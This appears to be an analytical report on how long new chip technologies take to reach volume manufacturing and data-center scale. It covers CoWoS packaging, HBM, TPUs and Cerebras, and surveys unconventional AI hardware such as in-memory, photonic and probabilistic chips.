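All the medians so far come from technologies that succeeded. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders chose the first six major improvements that came to mind rather than searching for slow ones, but this method favors technologies that became famous. They also note that their search for early prototypes was not exhaustive, so finding an older device could make any of their lags longer.

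Measuring the lag from the manufacturable demonstration tends to make it look short, because people usually identify that demonstration in hindsight and pick one close to production. The nanosheet device of 2017 looks like the right starting point partly because chipmakers went on to build something similar. A developer today cannot be sure that a device which looks manufacturable will resemble what chipmakers eventually build.

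The eleven cases are not independent, so they provide less evidence than eleven unrelated cases would. Intel was the first manufacturer for several of them, and gate-all-around transistors reused steps from three other entries.

The most serious omission is technologies that have not yet reached volume manufacturing. Carbon nanotube transistors, tunnel transistors, negative-capacitance transistors and spintronic logic have all worked in laboratories, but none is in volume manufacturing as a replacement for ordinary transistors. Statisticians call such cases *censored* because only the minimum length of the wait is known. Leaving them out makes the typical wait look too short, because the slowest technologies are the most likely to be excluded.

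An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose ten technologies each had a manufacturable demonstration. Six reached volume manufacturing after 4, 5, 6, 8, 12 and 14 years, and the other four had still not reached it after 7, 9, 13 and 20 years. The median for the six successes is 7 years.

Statisticians use the Kaplan–Meier method to include technologies that have not yet reached volume manufacturing. For each waiting time at which a technology arrived, they calculate what fraction of the technologies still being followed arrived then, and reduce the estimated share still waiting by that fraction. A technology that has waited 7 years so far counts in every step up to year 7, then drops out because its later years are unknown.

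| Year | Technologies still followed | Arrivals | Share still waiting afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 5 | 9 | 1 | 80% |
| 6 | 8 | 1 | 70% |
| 8 | 6 | 1 | 70% × 5/6 = 58% |
| 12 | 4 | 1 | 58% × 3/4 = 44% |
| 14 | 2 | 1 | 44% × 1/2 = 22% |

The share of technologies not yet in volume manufacturing first falls below half in year 12, so the median lag is 12 years instead of 7, even though the data for the six successes are the same.

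Even this estimate is probably too optimistic, because the method assumes that a technology still waiting after nine years has the same prospects as the others that got that far. Many stalled technologies have worse prospects, since their developers may have lost funding or found a fault they cannot fix. If none of the four stalled technologies in the example ever reaches volume manufacturing, the median becomes 13 years. With ten more like them, only six of the twenty technologies would ever reach it, which is too few for a median to exist.

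The same correction would lengthen the real estimates. Adding five technologies that have each waited more than 22 years since their first demonstration would raise that median from 18 years to at least 22. The true number of stalled technologies is surely much larger than five, but a count would depend on which laboratory devices should be included. Most laboratory devices appear in a paper or two and then disappear, often without any announcement that work has stopped.

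## How long does it take to grow from a first product to data-center scale?

A technology can be in volume manufacturing and still be too scarce to fill a large data center. The first graphics card with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) went on sale in 2015, but Nvidia was not shipping hundreds of thousands of accelerators with HBM every quarter until about 2023. TSMC's advanced packaging, Google's AI chips and Cerebras's wafer-sized processors have similar histories. Growth from first product to data-center scale has taken up to about eight to eleven years in these cases, and Cerebras has not yet reached that scale.

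### Half a million accelerators

Companies usually describe a large AI data center by the electric power it uses, and the biggest projects now run to a gigawatt or more. An accelerator, meaning a GPU or similar chip for AI, needs about 2 kW once its share of the cooling and supporting equipment is added in. A gigawatt is a million kilowatts, so it can run

1,000,000 kW / 2 kW = 500,000 accelerators

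The number of chips a gigawatt can run depends on the chip. Google runs its Ironwood chips, introduced in 2025, in groups of 9,216 that use nearly 10 megawatts, or about 1.1 kW per chip. A gigawatt could run almost twice as many Ironwood chips.

A young company may have sold 1,000 accelerators. The number of times its output has to double is

doublings = log₂(target / starting number)

Growing from 1,000 to a million takes ten doublings, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. That means ten years at one doubling a year, or five years at two. Stopping at 500,000 or starting from 2,000 would remove only one doubling, so the growth rate matters much more than the exact target.

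### CoWoS packaging

The leading AI chips depend on CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"), TSMC's method of packaging HBM and a processor together on an interposer.

Shang-Yi Chiang, who ran research and development at TSMC, proposed the project after returning from retirement in 2009. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Shang-Yi Chiang* (2022), he recalls asking for 400 engineers and $100 million of equipment and getting both immediately. Simulations suggested that putting a GPU next to its memory would improve performance almost as much as two new generations of chip technology.

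The engineering went quickly, but TSMC could not find customers. Nvidia liked the idea but turned it down. One of its managers complained that TSMC wanted a 30% margin when packaging companies accepted 5%, and that TSMC was less flexible about inventory. Chiang later realized that a customer who built a product on an untried technology was also risking its whole company. Only Xilinx, which made reprogrammable chips, signed up, and it used the technology just to join four chips into one very large one. It ordered 50 wafers a month, and Chiang says he became a joke within TSMC.

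A Qualcomm executive mentioned over dinner that the company would pay one cent per square millimeter, while CoWoS cost seven. TSMC's engineers then designed a simpler, slower package for one cent, which sold very well and helped win Apple's business. This account relies on one man's memories about ten years after the events, but the price difference explains why CoWoS stayed small until there were customers who needed its performance enough to pay seven times as much.

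TSMC's web page *CoWoS®* dates volume production of the technology to 2012 and lists Nvidia's GP100 processor as a 2016 product. By August 2019, customers had more than 60 designs in production or development. TSMC publishes growth rates but seldom wafer numbers, so the yearly figures come from analysts and suppliers. Capacity was 8,000 wafers a month in 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Accelerates Expansion of Advanced Packaging Facilities*, which warned that its sources were unofficial. TrendForce, on DRAMeXchange, expected 12,000 by the end of that year. TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024) gives 35,000 for 2024. Figures for later years come from equipment makers, as reported in Eastmoney's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026).

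The last column of the table shows how long it would take, at each level of output, to package one gigawatt's worth of accelerators. The calculation assumes an interposer of 2,700 square millimeters, the largest TSMC offers in plain silicon. About 16 of these fit on a wafer, so 500,000 accelerators need about 31,000 wafers if every package works.

| Date | CoWoS wafers a month | Time to package 500,000 accelerators |
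|---|---|---|
| about 2012 | 50 (Xilinx's orders) | 52 years |
| 2023 | 8,000 | 4 months |
| end of 2023 | 12,000 | 2½ months |
| 2024 | 35,000 | 4 weeks |
| 2025 | 70,000 | 2 weeks |
| end of 2026 (expected) | over 130,000 | 1 week |
| 2027 (target) | about 200,000 | 5 days |

TSMC's growth rate is consistent with these estimates. The Star's *TSMC says global chip market to hit $1.5 trillion by 2030* (2026) reports that the company expects CoWoS capacity to grow by more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, or about 19-fold in all.

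Forecasts of CoWoS capacity have been too low, while forecasts for EUV were too optimistic. In 2023, TSMC reportedly planned at most 16,600 wafers a month for the end of 2024, and it reached about twice that. In December 2024, TrendForce relayed a forecast of 90,000 wafers a month for the end of 2026, which TSMC is now expected to beat by more than 40%. By 2023 TSMC knew how to make the packages and had customers waiting, so it could expand by building more of the same, whereas EUV's developers still had to solve a technical problem.

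The shortage has eased. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) reported in June that investors expected the gap between supply and demand to halve by the end of the year. In August the head of TSMC's packaging business, Jun He, said the company was "getting very close" to meeting demand, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026).

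### High-bandwidth memory after 2015

Nvidia announced its first data-center GPU with HBM, the Tesla P100, in April 2016, according to Daily Chip Digest's *Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate (CoWoS®)*. That was less than a year after AMD's graphics card. But in 2023, eight years after the first product, HBM still made up only 2% of the industry's DRAM capacity, measured in bits, according to a 2024 TrendForce estimate. TrendForce forecast 5% for 2024 and over 10% for 2025. HBM costs much more per bit than ordinary DRAM, so its estimated share of revenue was higher, at 8% for 2023, about 21% for 2024 and over 30% for 2025.

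Demand for accelerators rose sharply after ChatGPT was released in late 2022. In 2023, SemiAnalysis' *AI Capacity Constraints* reported that Nvidia was increasing production of its H100 processor, which uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), to more than 400,000 a quarter. At 2 kW each, one quarter's output would use 0.8 gigawatts. HBM had therefore reached data-center scale by 2023, and probably somewhat earlier, because Nvidia had been selling data-center GPUs with HBM since 2016.

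Packaging capacity limited AI chip production first, and memory supply did so later. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), four American designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging output in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then added capacity, while newer chips needed more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), about twice as much as the H200. By May 2026 all three HBM makers had effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expected the shortage to last through 2027. Some customers had reportedly offered to pay for SK hynix's new production lines, including the EUV machines.

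Epoch AI estimates that the four designers spent $22 billion on chip components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025. Memory's share of this spending rose from 52% to 63% between early 2024 and late 2025. That implies they spent roughly $12 billion on HBM in 2024 and $32 billion in 2025, although higher prices may explain part of the increase.

HBM's share of DRAM revenue has become a poor measure of its growth, because ordinary DRAM has also become expensive. The industry's DRAM revenue reached $192.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures reported in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026). Even if the four designers were buying HBM at four times their 2025 rate, or about $32 billion a quarter, their purchases would make up only 17% of that revenue. HBM output may therefore have grown quickly in 2026 while its share of revenue fell.

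Samsung expected its sales of HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, to more than triple between the second and third quarters of 2026 (Chen, 2026, *Samsung sees tripled HBM4 sales in 3Q26*). Sales of a new generation can grow this fast because it replaces one that the company already makes and sells to the same customers.

Even with larger budgets, the big cloud companies may not buy many more accelerators. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that their capital spending will rise 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027, with DRAM and flash memory taking 47% of it in 2026 and 68% in 2027. If so, for every $100 of capital spending in 2025, these companies will have about $105 left for everything except memory in 2026 and $95 in 2027. A 68% share would be extraordinary, and the forecast could easily be too high, but even a much smaller share would absorb a good part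 of the extra money.

### Google's TPU

The first deployment can be quick when one company designs the chip, writes the software and uses the chip itself. In 2013 Google's engineers calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the company would need to double the computing capacity of its data centers. They designed the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip for running neural networks, and Google had it working in data centers in 2015, about fifteen months after the project began.

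The chip required no new manufacturing technology. It was made on a 28 nm process that was already several years old and used ordinary DDR3 memory, and its circuit board fitted into a hard-disk slot in Google's existing servers.

Google's TPUs probably took less than eleven years to grow from first deployment to a gigawatt of capacity. In October 2025 the AI company Anthropic announced that it would use up to a million TPUs, with well over a gigawatt of capacity due to start running in 2026, eleven years after the first deployment. Google publishes few totals, but its own use probably passed a gigawatt earlier. Today's TPUs also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging, so Google now competes with Nvidia for the scarcest parts.

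### Cerebras's wafer-scale chip

Most chipmakers cut a wafer into dozens of processors or more. Cerebras, an American company founded in 2016, makes a single processor from almost the whole wafer, so that data can move between its parts without leaving the silicon. It showed the first version in August 2019. The current version, which TSMC makes with a 5 nm process, has 900,000 cores and 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory. It uses neither HBM nor an interposer, so the shortages of those two components, the worst of the past three years, have not affected it directly.

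Cerebras has grown slowly for most of its life. In 2023 it built a supercomputer from 64 of its machines, each with one wafer-sized processor. At roughly 25 kW per machine, that is about 1.6 MW. In 2025 it opened a site in Oklahoma City with more than 300 machines, or about 7.5 MW. Revenue grew 76% that year to $510 million, but 86% of it came from two organizations in the United Arab Emirates (Burke, 2026, *Cerebras S-1 Teardown*).

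OpenAI then ordered far more than Cerebras had ever built. In December 2025 it agreed to buy 750 megawatts of computing capacity for more than $20 billion, with an option on another 1.25 gigawatts through 2030, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The companies plan to bring the 750 megawatts online in stages through 2028. If they succeed, Cerebras will have reached data-center scale about nine years after it showed its first chip.

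Reaching 750 megawatts in three years would require Cerebras to grow faster than it has so far. At 25 kW each, 750 megawatts is about 30,000 machines. Growing from 300 machines to 30,000 in that time takes 6.6 doublings, or more than two a year. The company also had machines at other sites, but even if it had 1,000 in all by the end of 2025, it would need almost five doublings.

Cerebras's latest results show strong growth, though not at that pace. Core revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $230.9 million, up 70% from a year earlier, and the company had a backlog of $26 billion, according to Wheatley's *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* (2026). Cerebras expects full-year core revenue of $940 million to $960 million, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026). That is less than 5% of the value of OpenAI's contract. Revenue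 understates what Cerebras has installed, since cloud customers pay over several years, but most of the work is clearly still to be done. Cerebras also expects the first revenue from a deal with Microsoft in early 2027.

### Buildings, machines and materials

A new fab takes about three years to build and equip. In 2024, TSMC planned to start building its second fab in Kumamoto, Japan, by the end of the year and to open it by the end of 2027. Packaging plants can take less time, especially in an existing building. TSMC bought a display factory in Tainan in August 2024 and expected to begin small-scale packaging there by the end of 2025, about 16 months later. It also planned to build nine phases of fabs and packaging plants in 2026, with contractors working around the clock at almost all the new sites.

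Each plant then needs machines. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* that packaging equipment took at least seven to nine months from order to shipment in July 2026. TSMC had not yet decided which suppliers would get its 2027 orders, and the suppliers worried about delivering on time. A machine ordered at the start of August would ship between March and May 2027, and TSMC would still have to install and test it. The equipment makers also have to expand, and they may hesitate to do so without firm orders.

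Materials can run short as well. In August 2026 he named memory and ABF substrates as bottlenecks. ABF substrates are the layered boards that carry a finished package. When one supplier runs out, manufacturers buy from several, but the different suppliers' boards bend and expand slightly differently, which makes assembly harder.

### Customers and software

A customer has to test a new component before building thousands of servers around it. TSMC now plans to define these tests a year before mass production and to publish the conditions six quarters ahead, so that suppliers and server makers can prepare at the same time. The company says that working in parallel has cut development time for each CoWoS generation from about two years to one. Parallel work speeds up new versions of a product that customers already trust, but it would have helped less in 2012, when hardly anyone wanted to try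 CoWoS.

Software can slow a ramp even when the factory has spare capacity. Nvidia's P100 ran programs that customers had already written for its older GPUs, and Google could rewrite its own. A new company's customers may have to adapt their programs to an unfamiliar chip. Cerebras increasingly avoids this problem by running the machines itself and selling access to them. In the third quarter, its revenue from cloud and other services grew 265% from a year earlier to $141.9 million, while hardware revenue fell by more than 25% to $68.9 million. But Cerebras has to pay for the machines and the data centers before customers pay to use them. It has borrowed $1 billion from OpenAI and was looking for more financing in November.

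### Existing fabs and dedicated lines

If an existing fab can make a chip, supplying data centers with it takes little of the fab's output. Suppose each accelerator contains two processor chips of 8 square centimeters each, like Nvidia's B200. At a leading fab's defect density, a wafer yields at most about 45 working chips. A million of these chips, enough for a gigawatt, would take at least 22,000 wafers, or a little over one month's output from a fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month. Cerebras would need about 30,000 wafers for OpenAI's 750 megawatts, plus replacements for any that fail.

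Capacity of this kind is also easier to obtain, because it already exists and other industries use most of it. In 2025 the four large designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM, by value, but only about 12% of advanced logic production. A designer who needs more processor wafers can outbid a phone maker, while one who needs more HBM has to wait for a new production line. This advantage has shrunk. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that by September 2026 TSMC's 3 nm and 2 nm processes were also in short supply, and that Nvidia and Apple held most of the advanced capacity. An older process, such as the 5 nm one that Cerebras uses, may be easier to get.

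A product that needs its own production line has to start from almost nothing. A pilot line that makes 100 wafers a month, with as many good chips per wafer as in the example above, would need more than 18 years to make enough chips for a gigawatt. Making them in one year would take almost 1,900 wafers a month, so the line would have to double in size more than four times, with new machines each time.

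TSMC's planned successor to CoWoS, called CoPoS, suggests how long such a line takes even for a large company with a waiting customer. CoPoS replaces the round wafer with a rectangular panel, which wastes less space around the edges but needs different equipment. TSMC set up a research line in 2025 and aims for pilot production in mid-2027. TrendForce expects full mass production to begin in 2028 or 2029, three to four years after the research line was set up, with Nvidia as the first customer.

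### One doubling a year, or two?

The next table compares the growth rates measured so far. The last column shows how long ten doublings would take at each rate, enough to grow from 1,000 units to about a million.

| Ramp | Growth | Doublings a year | Years for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS, 2012 to 2023 | 50 to 8,000 wafers a month | 0.7 | 15 |
| CoWoS, end of 2023 to end of 2026 | 12,000 to 130,000 wafers a month | 1.1 | 9 |
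| HBM bought by four designers, 2024 to 2025 | $12 billion to $32 billion | 1.4 | 7 |
| Cerebras's largest installation, 2023 to 2025 | 64 to 300 machines | 1.1 | 9 |
| Cerebras's revenue, 2024 to 2026 | $290 million to $950 million | 0.9 | 12 |

None of these reached two doublings a year. Only HBM came close to one and a half, and that was over a single year in which prices may also have risen. These were some of the best-funded expansions in the industry, made when customers were offering to pay for the factories. A new kind of hardware with weaker demand would probably grow more slowly, as CoWoS did before 2023.

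Growth from a small base can be faster. A company making 1,000 units can double its output by ordering a few more wafers from an existing fab, while TSMC has to construct new buildings to double its own. Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, reached hundreds of thousands of units a quarter within about two years because the factories, software and customers were already in place. Cerebras has some of the same advantages. It buys its wafers from TSMC, and OpenAI has committed to spending $20 billion with it, so its deliveries to OpenAI through 2028 will be a good test of whether a newcomer can keep doubling its output twice a year.

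## How far along is today's unconventional AI hardware?

Production of Google's TPU and Cerebras's wafer-sized processor could grow quickly because both are digital chips that existing fabs could make. Unconventional AI hardware, meaning AI chips that use a different device, physical effect or architecture from a GPU, does not always have that advantage. The best historical comparison for how long a chip will take to reach volume manufacturing depends on what is new about it, because that determines how much of the existing industry its maker can use.

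The candidates fall into three groups. The first changes only the architecture and uses standard CMOS. The second computes with analog currents, light, random noise or brain-like pulses, but uses processes that foundries (fabs that make chips for other companies) largely offer already. The third needs volume production of a new device or material, as STT-MRAM did. By late 2026, chips from the first group could run complete language models, those from the second mostly ran small models or parts of larger ones, and the third group was still at the test-chip stage. No published figures show any of the three near data-center scale.

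### What these chips try to speed up

Most of the work in a neural network consists of multiplying a list of inputs by a grid of weights, the numbers that the network learned in training. Each output is a weighted sum:

*y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, has 8 billion weights and uses nearly all of them to produce each token, or piece of a word. A GPU keeps the weights in high-bandwidth memory and has to fetch them for each token. At two bytes per weight, they take up 16 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200 can read 4.8 terabytes a second, so it cannot produce more than about 300 tokens a second for a single user. Its total output can be far higher, because it can serve many users at once and use each weight for all of them after fetching it.

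Most unconventional chips try to avoid fetching weights from memory by multiplying where the weights are stored. Their makers usually report efficiency in operations per joule. Nvidia's H100 performs up to 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second at 700 watts, or about 1.4 trillion per joule. Figures for new hardware can look much better than that if they cover only the multiplying circuits and leave out the memory and the rest of the system.

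### Group one: new architectures in ordinary CMOS

Digital in-memory computing puts small multipliers and adders among the cells of an SRAM. The weights travel a very short distance, and the answer is exact because every signal is a one or a zero. Duncan Elliott and colleagues at the University of Toronto described a memory with built-in processors in 1992. In 2021, TSMC showed a version for neural networks that reached 89 trillion operations per joule, but that figure covers a single 64-kilobit block rather than a complete processor.

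IBM has tested a closely related design at a more useful scale. Its NorthPole chip, first published in 2023, places memory beside each of 256 cores. In November 2025, IBM described a rack of 288 NorthPole cards that ran three copies of an 8-billion-weight language model. Each copy served 28 users, each of whom got a new token every 2.8 milliseconds, for a total of 30,000 tokens a second. The rack, including memory and servers, used 30 kilowatts, or about 1 joule per token. NorthPole is a research prototype, so IBM does not sell it as an ordinary product.

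The American company d-Matrix sells AI hardware that computes inside its memory. It announced its Corsair card in November 2024 and planned general availability for the second quarter of 2025. Each card has 2 gigabytes of SRAM that can compute, about one-seventieth of the memory on an H200, plus slower memory for whatever does not fit. TSMC makes the chips with an existing process, so no manufacturing step remains to be developed. But SRAM takes up a lot of silicon, so a large model has to be spread over many cards.

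Taalas, founded in Toronto in 2023, builds a model's weights into the chip. The wiring fixes the weight each multiplier uses, and the chip has no rewritable memory for weights. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reports that the first test chip, HC1, ran Llama 3.1 8B at close to 17,000 tokens a second. TSMC made HC1 with a 6 nm process, so the chip was already manufacturable when it was first demonstrated in February 2026, three years after the company was founded.

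Taalas said HC1 was 73 times as fast as an H200 at a tenth of the power. That would put the H200 at about 233 tokens a second, close to its limit of 300 for one user, so the comparison seems to leave out the GPU's ability to serve many users at once. Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026) puts HC1 at 48 times the speed of Nvidia's GPUs, perhaps because it uses a different GPU, and its power at about 200 watts. That is more than a quarter of the H200's maximum of 700 watts, so Taalas's "a tenth of the power" must count more than the two chips.

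At 200 watts, HC1 uses about 0.012 joules per token. An H200 producing 233 tokens a second at full power uses 3 joules per token, roughly 250 times as much. If the same GPU produced a total of 10,000 tokens a second for many users, it would use 0.07 joules per token, and HC1's advantage would shrink to a factor of six, which is still large for a first test chip. Taalas achieved some of this gain by storing the weights with only three or six bits each, which it acknowledged made the model's answers somewhat worse.

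A finished Taalas chip runs one model, which customers can adjust only with a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights. Any larger change requires a new chip, although only two of its more than 100 layers differ. Taalas says it can prepare the new design in about two months. The fab then has to make the wafers, which could take weeks instead of months if it kept part-finished wafers in stock and added those two layers near the end.

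Larger models make this harder. The planned second chip, HC2, is for models of about 20 billion weights. A model with a trillion weights would need about 50 chips, and each would need its own version of the two layers because it would hold a different part of the model. The owner would have to keep using that model long enough to pay for the chips, but companies in this field replace their best models every few months.

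In August 2026, AMD agreed to buy Taalas and expected to complete the purchase in the fourth quarter. According to SiliconANGLE, AMD wants to install Taalas's chips next to its own GPUs and let customers program both with the same software. Nvidia had already licensed technology from Groq, a maker of chips that keep weights in SRAM, in a reported $20 billion deal in December 2025, and it unveiled a processor based on that technology the following March. Both companies evidently think that chips specialized for running models will sell, and both can provide the factories and customers that the chips would otherwise lack. HC1 is still a test chip, and Taalas has not yet made a product in volume.

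### Group two: analog computing in memory

Analog in-memory computing does arithmetic using the physics of electric circuits. The weights are stored in a grid of memory cells, and each cell's conductance, or how easily current flows through it, represents one weight. The chip applies the inputs as voltages to the rows, and the current through each cell equals the voltage multiplied by the conductance. The currents in each column flow into a shared wire, where they add up to a weighted sum of the inputs. The chip computes the sums for all columns at once.

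The rest of the computer is digital, so the chip has to convert numbers into voltages and the resulting currents back into numbers. A grid of *N* by *N* cells performs *N*² multiplications but needs only 2*N* conversions:

multiplications per conversion = *N*² / 2*N* = *N* / 2

A grid of 256 by 256 cells performs 128 multiplications per conversion, while an 8 by 8 grid performs only four. Small laboratory devices can therefore look efficient only if their makers leave the converters out of the efficiency figures.

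The other limit is noise, because an analog circuit with 8-bit precision has to distinguish 256 levels, while a digital circuit has to distinguish only two. If random noise sets the limit, each extra bit of precision takes about four times the energy, because the noise has to be halved.

In 1989, the same year as Hitachi's DELTA transistor, Intel presented an analog chip that stored 10,240 weights in floating-gate cells, the kind used in flash memory. In 2021 the American company Mythic announced a flash-based chip that could hold about 80 million weights and perform up to 25 trillion operations a second. Holding Llama 3.1 8B would take about 100 chips of that size. Mythic ran out of money in 2022 and then recovered with new investors. Its *Accelerate AI Innovation Today* now lists four products, for uses from cars to language models, and says the technology has "real-world deployments",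 without saying how many.

EnCharge AI, which grew out of work at Princeton University, uses SRAM and adds up charge instead of current. Each cell multiplies one bit by another and stores the result on a metal capacitor. The capacitors in a column share their charge, so the column's voltage gives the sum. A capacitor's value depends mostly on its dimensions, which fabs control very well, so the cells vary less than transistors do. The Princeton group published a classifier built into a standard SRAM in 2016. EnCharge announced its first product, the EN100, in May 2025, specified at more than 200 trillion operations a second in 8.25 watts. That is 24 trillion operations per joule, compared with about 2.8 trillion for an H100 at the same 8-bit precision.

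A specification is weaker evidence than a measurement on a complete model. The EN100 is also designed for laptops and workstations, and its power budget leaves little for moving a large model's weights in and out. Still, ordinary foundries can make both companies' chips, although flash cells are available only in older processes. For data centers, manufacturers still need to produce large analog arrays that all give the same answers. Engineers may have to measure and correct each chip, which would make testing slower.

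### Group two: photonic processors

A photonic processor represents numbers by the brightness or phase of light. It multiplies by sending the light through a component that transmits a fraction equal to the weight. A detector then collects several beams and converts their sum into a current. Light of different colors can pass through the same component at once, so the processor can do several multiplications in parallel.

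Joseph Goodman and colleagues at Stanford computed Fourier transforms with light in 1978. In 2017, an MIT group brought the idea to a silicon chip and used it to recognize spoken vowels. The chip identified about 77% correctly, compared with 92% for a digital computer running the same neural network. Similar imprecision limited most later devices to simple tasks.

Lightmatter, a company whose founders came from MIT, produced the best measured result. Its paper *A New Kind of Computer* (2025) describes a package of six chips with 50 billion transistors and a million photonic components. The package ran ResNet (image classification), BERT (text analysis) and a program that plays Atari games. The networks needed no retraining and were nearly as accurate as with 32-bit digital arithmetic.

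Lightmatter's processor performed 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second using 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of optical power. These figures are more informative than most because they cover the whole packaged processor, including its control chips. They come to 0.82 trillion operations per joule, a little over half of what an H100 can do. Lightmatter built a rack for 64 of these processors. Together they would be roughly as fast as four H100s, but the processors alone would use almost twice as much power as the H100s.

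Reviews of the field often give a very different impression. *What is next for LLMs?*, a 2025 survey of photonic chips for language models, concludes that the most advanced photonic systems already surpass electronic ones in efficiency "by orders of magnitude". Its table lists an Nvidia GPU at 0.63 trillion operations per joule, less than half the H100's figure. More importantly, the photonic results come from devices of very different sizes, and small ones can leave out parts that a working processor needs. Lightmatter's complete package is better evidence of what photonics could do in 2025.

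Research devices can be limited to very small calculations. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) describes a processor that is easy to use, because it fits into a standard rack and accepts networks written in PyTorch, the most common software for AI research. But it has nine inputs and three outputs, so it can apply only 27 weights at a time. It would need more than 600,000 passes to process a single grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, an ordinary size in a language model.

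Capacity is a problem even for Lightmatter's design. If each of its million photonic components held a weight, the processor would have to reload them 8,000 times to produce one token with Llama 3.1 8B. The weights would come from electronic memory, so the processor would wait for the same data as a GPU. Photonic components are also hard to shrink, because most have to be larger than the wavelength of the light.

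Microsoft researchers described another optical computer in 2025, built from tiny lights, a modulator and a camera sensor. It repeats a calculation in a loop until the answer settles, so it needs to convert between digital and analog signals only at the start and end. It classified small images and solved optimization problems, handling 256 weights at once and up to 4,096 by dividing the work into steps. The researchers estimated that a much larger version could reach 500 trillion operations per joule, but nobody has built one.

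The German company Q.ANT is the most active in selling photonic computers. It makes its chips from lithium niobate, a crystal that changes the phase of light very quickly when a voltage is applied. *Photonic Matrix Computing*, a 2021 review, called the material a promising alternative compatible with silicon photonics. Ordinary fabs do not use it, so Q.ANT opened a small production line in Stuttgart in 2025. This puts its hardware on the border between groups two and three. Also in 2025, one of its earlier machines went to the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre near Munich.

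On November 17, 2026, Q.ANT (2026) unveiled a processor that also performs Fourier transforms, which break a signal down into waves of different frequencies. In the demonstration, an AMD GPU ran most of a language model, and the photonic chip replaced an attention layer, the part that relates each token to the others. Google researchers had shown in 2021 that Fourier transforms could replace attention in BERT-like models and keep 92–97% of their accuracy on a standard set of language tests. Q.ANT did not report the accuracy, speed or energy use of its demonstration.

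Doing this step in light probably doesn't save much energy. Digital chips use a shortcut, the fast Fourier transform, that needs only about 12 steps per number for a list of 4,096 numbers. An optical chip has to convert each number into light and back again, so it saves energy only if these two conversions use less energy than the 12 digital steps. Q.ANT argues more broadly that programmers will find new models that suit the hardware. It released software for them in September, offers access to real machines through the cloud company IONOS, and plans commercial systems with the new processor for the second half of 2027.

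Photonic computing still lacks volume production of complete packages, with lasers, photonic chips and control chips, at a price that their performance justifies. Lightmatter, which has the strongest photonic processor, has turned for now to connecting chips. It wrote in a 2025 post that it was "fully committed" to this work, and the products that Lightmatter (2026) presented at an October trade show were for co-packaged optics, which moves data and does not compute. The company thus decided that its customers needed light more for communication than for computing.

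### Group two: thermodynamic and probabilistic chips

Ordinary chips spend energy on suppressing noise. Probabilistic chips, which some companies call thermodynamic, use the noise to generate random answers with chosen probabilities. Their basic element is the *p-bit*, a circuit that flickers between 0 and 1. The probability of a 1 depends on the p-bit's own setting and on the states of its neighbors:

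probability of 1 = 1 / (1 + e^(−*I*)), with *I* = *b* + *J*₁*s*₁ + *J*₂*s*₂ + …

Here *b* is the setting, each *s* is a neighbor's state and each *J* is the strength of the connection to that neighbor. A large positive *I* makes a 1 almost certain, and an *I* of zero makes it a coin toss. If the chip keeps updating its p-bits by this rule, combinations that fit the connections well appear more often, and reading the p-bits gives samples from a probability distribution. Some AI models and many optimization problems need this kind of sampling, which a digital chip has to simulate with random numbers and a lot of arithmetic.

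Researchers from Purdue and Tohoku universities demonstrated probabilistic computing in 2019 with eight p-bits, made from unstable versions of the magnetic cells in STT-MRAM, and used them to factor numbers up to 945. UC Santa Barbara's *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* describes a far larger machine that overcame the limits on capacity and memory bandwidth that had confined earlier machines to a single chip.

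The American company Extropic makes p-bits from standard CMOS transistors. Its test chip X0 dates from the first quarter of 2025, according to Extropic's *Thermodynamic Hardware*. A desktop system for researchers followed in the third quarter. It connects X0 chips to an ordinary processor and an FPGA, a digital chip that users can reconfigure (Extropic's *Inside X0 and XTR-0* (2025)). The company has shipped dozens of these systems.

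The next chip, Z1, is much bigger. Extropic's *From One to One Billion* (2026) describes it as having 269,568 p-bits, each connected to sixteen neighbors, and using under 1 watt. The chip divides the p-bits into sets in which no two are neighbors and updates all the p-bits in a set at once, more than 50 million times a second. It has 215,904 adjustable connection strengths. Sixteen neighbors for every p-bit would make about 2.2 million connections, so roughly ten connections presumably share each strength. If every strength served as one weight, holding all of Llama 3.1 8B would take about 37,000 chips.

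Extropic had *taped out* its Z1 chip by the summer of 2026, meaning that it had finished the design and sent it to a fab. The chip's performance figures are therefore predictions. Extropic expects up to 10,000 times the energy efficiency of a GPU "for the right workloads", but much less for language models. Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) presents models that resemble transformers, the usual design for language models, and estimates an advantage of over 100 times compared with an H100 GPU.

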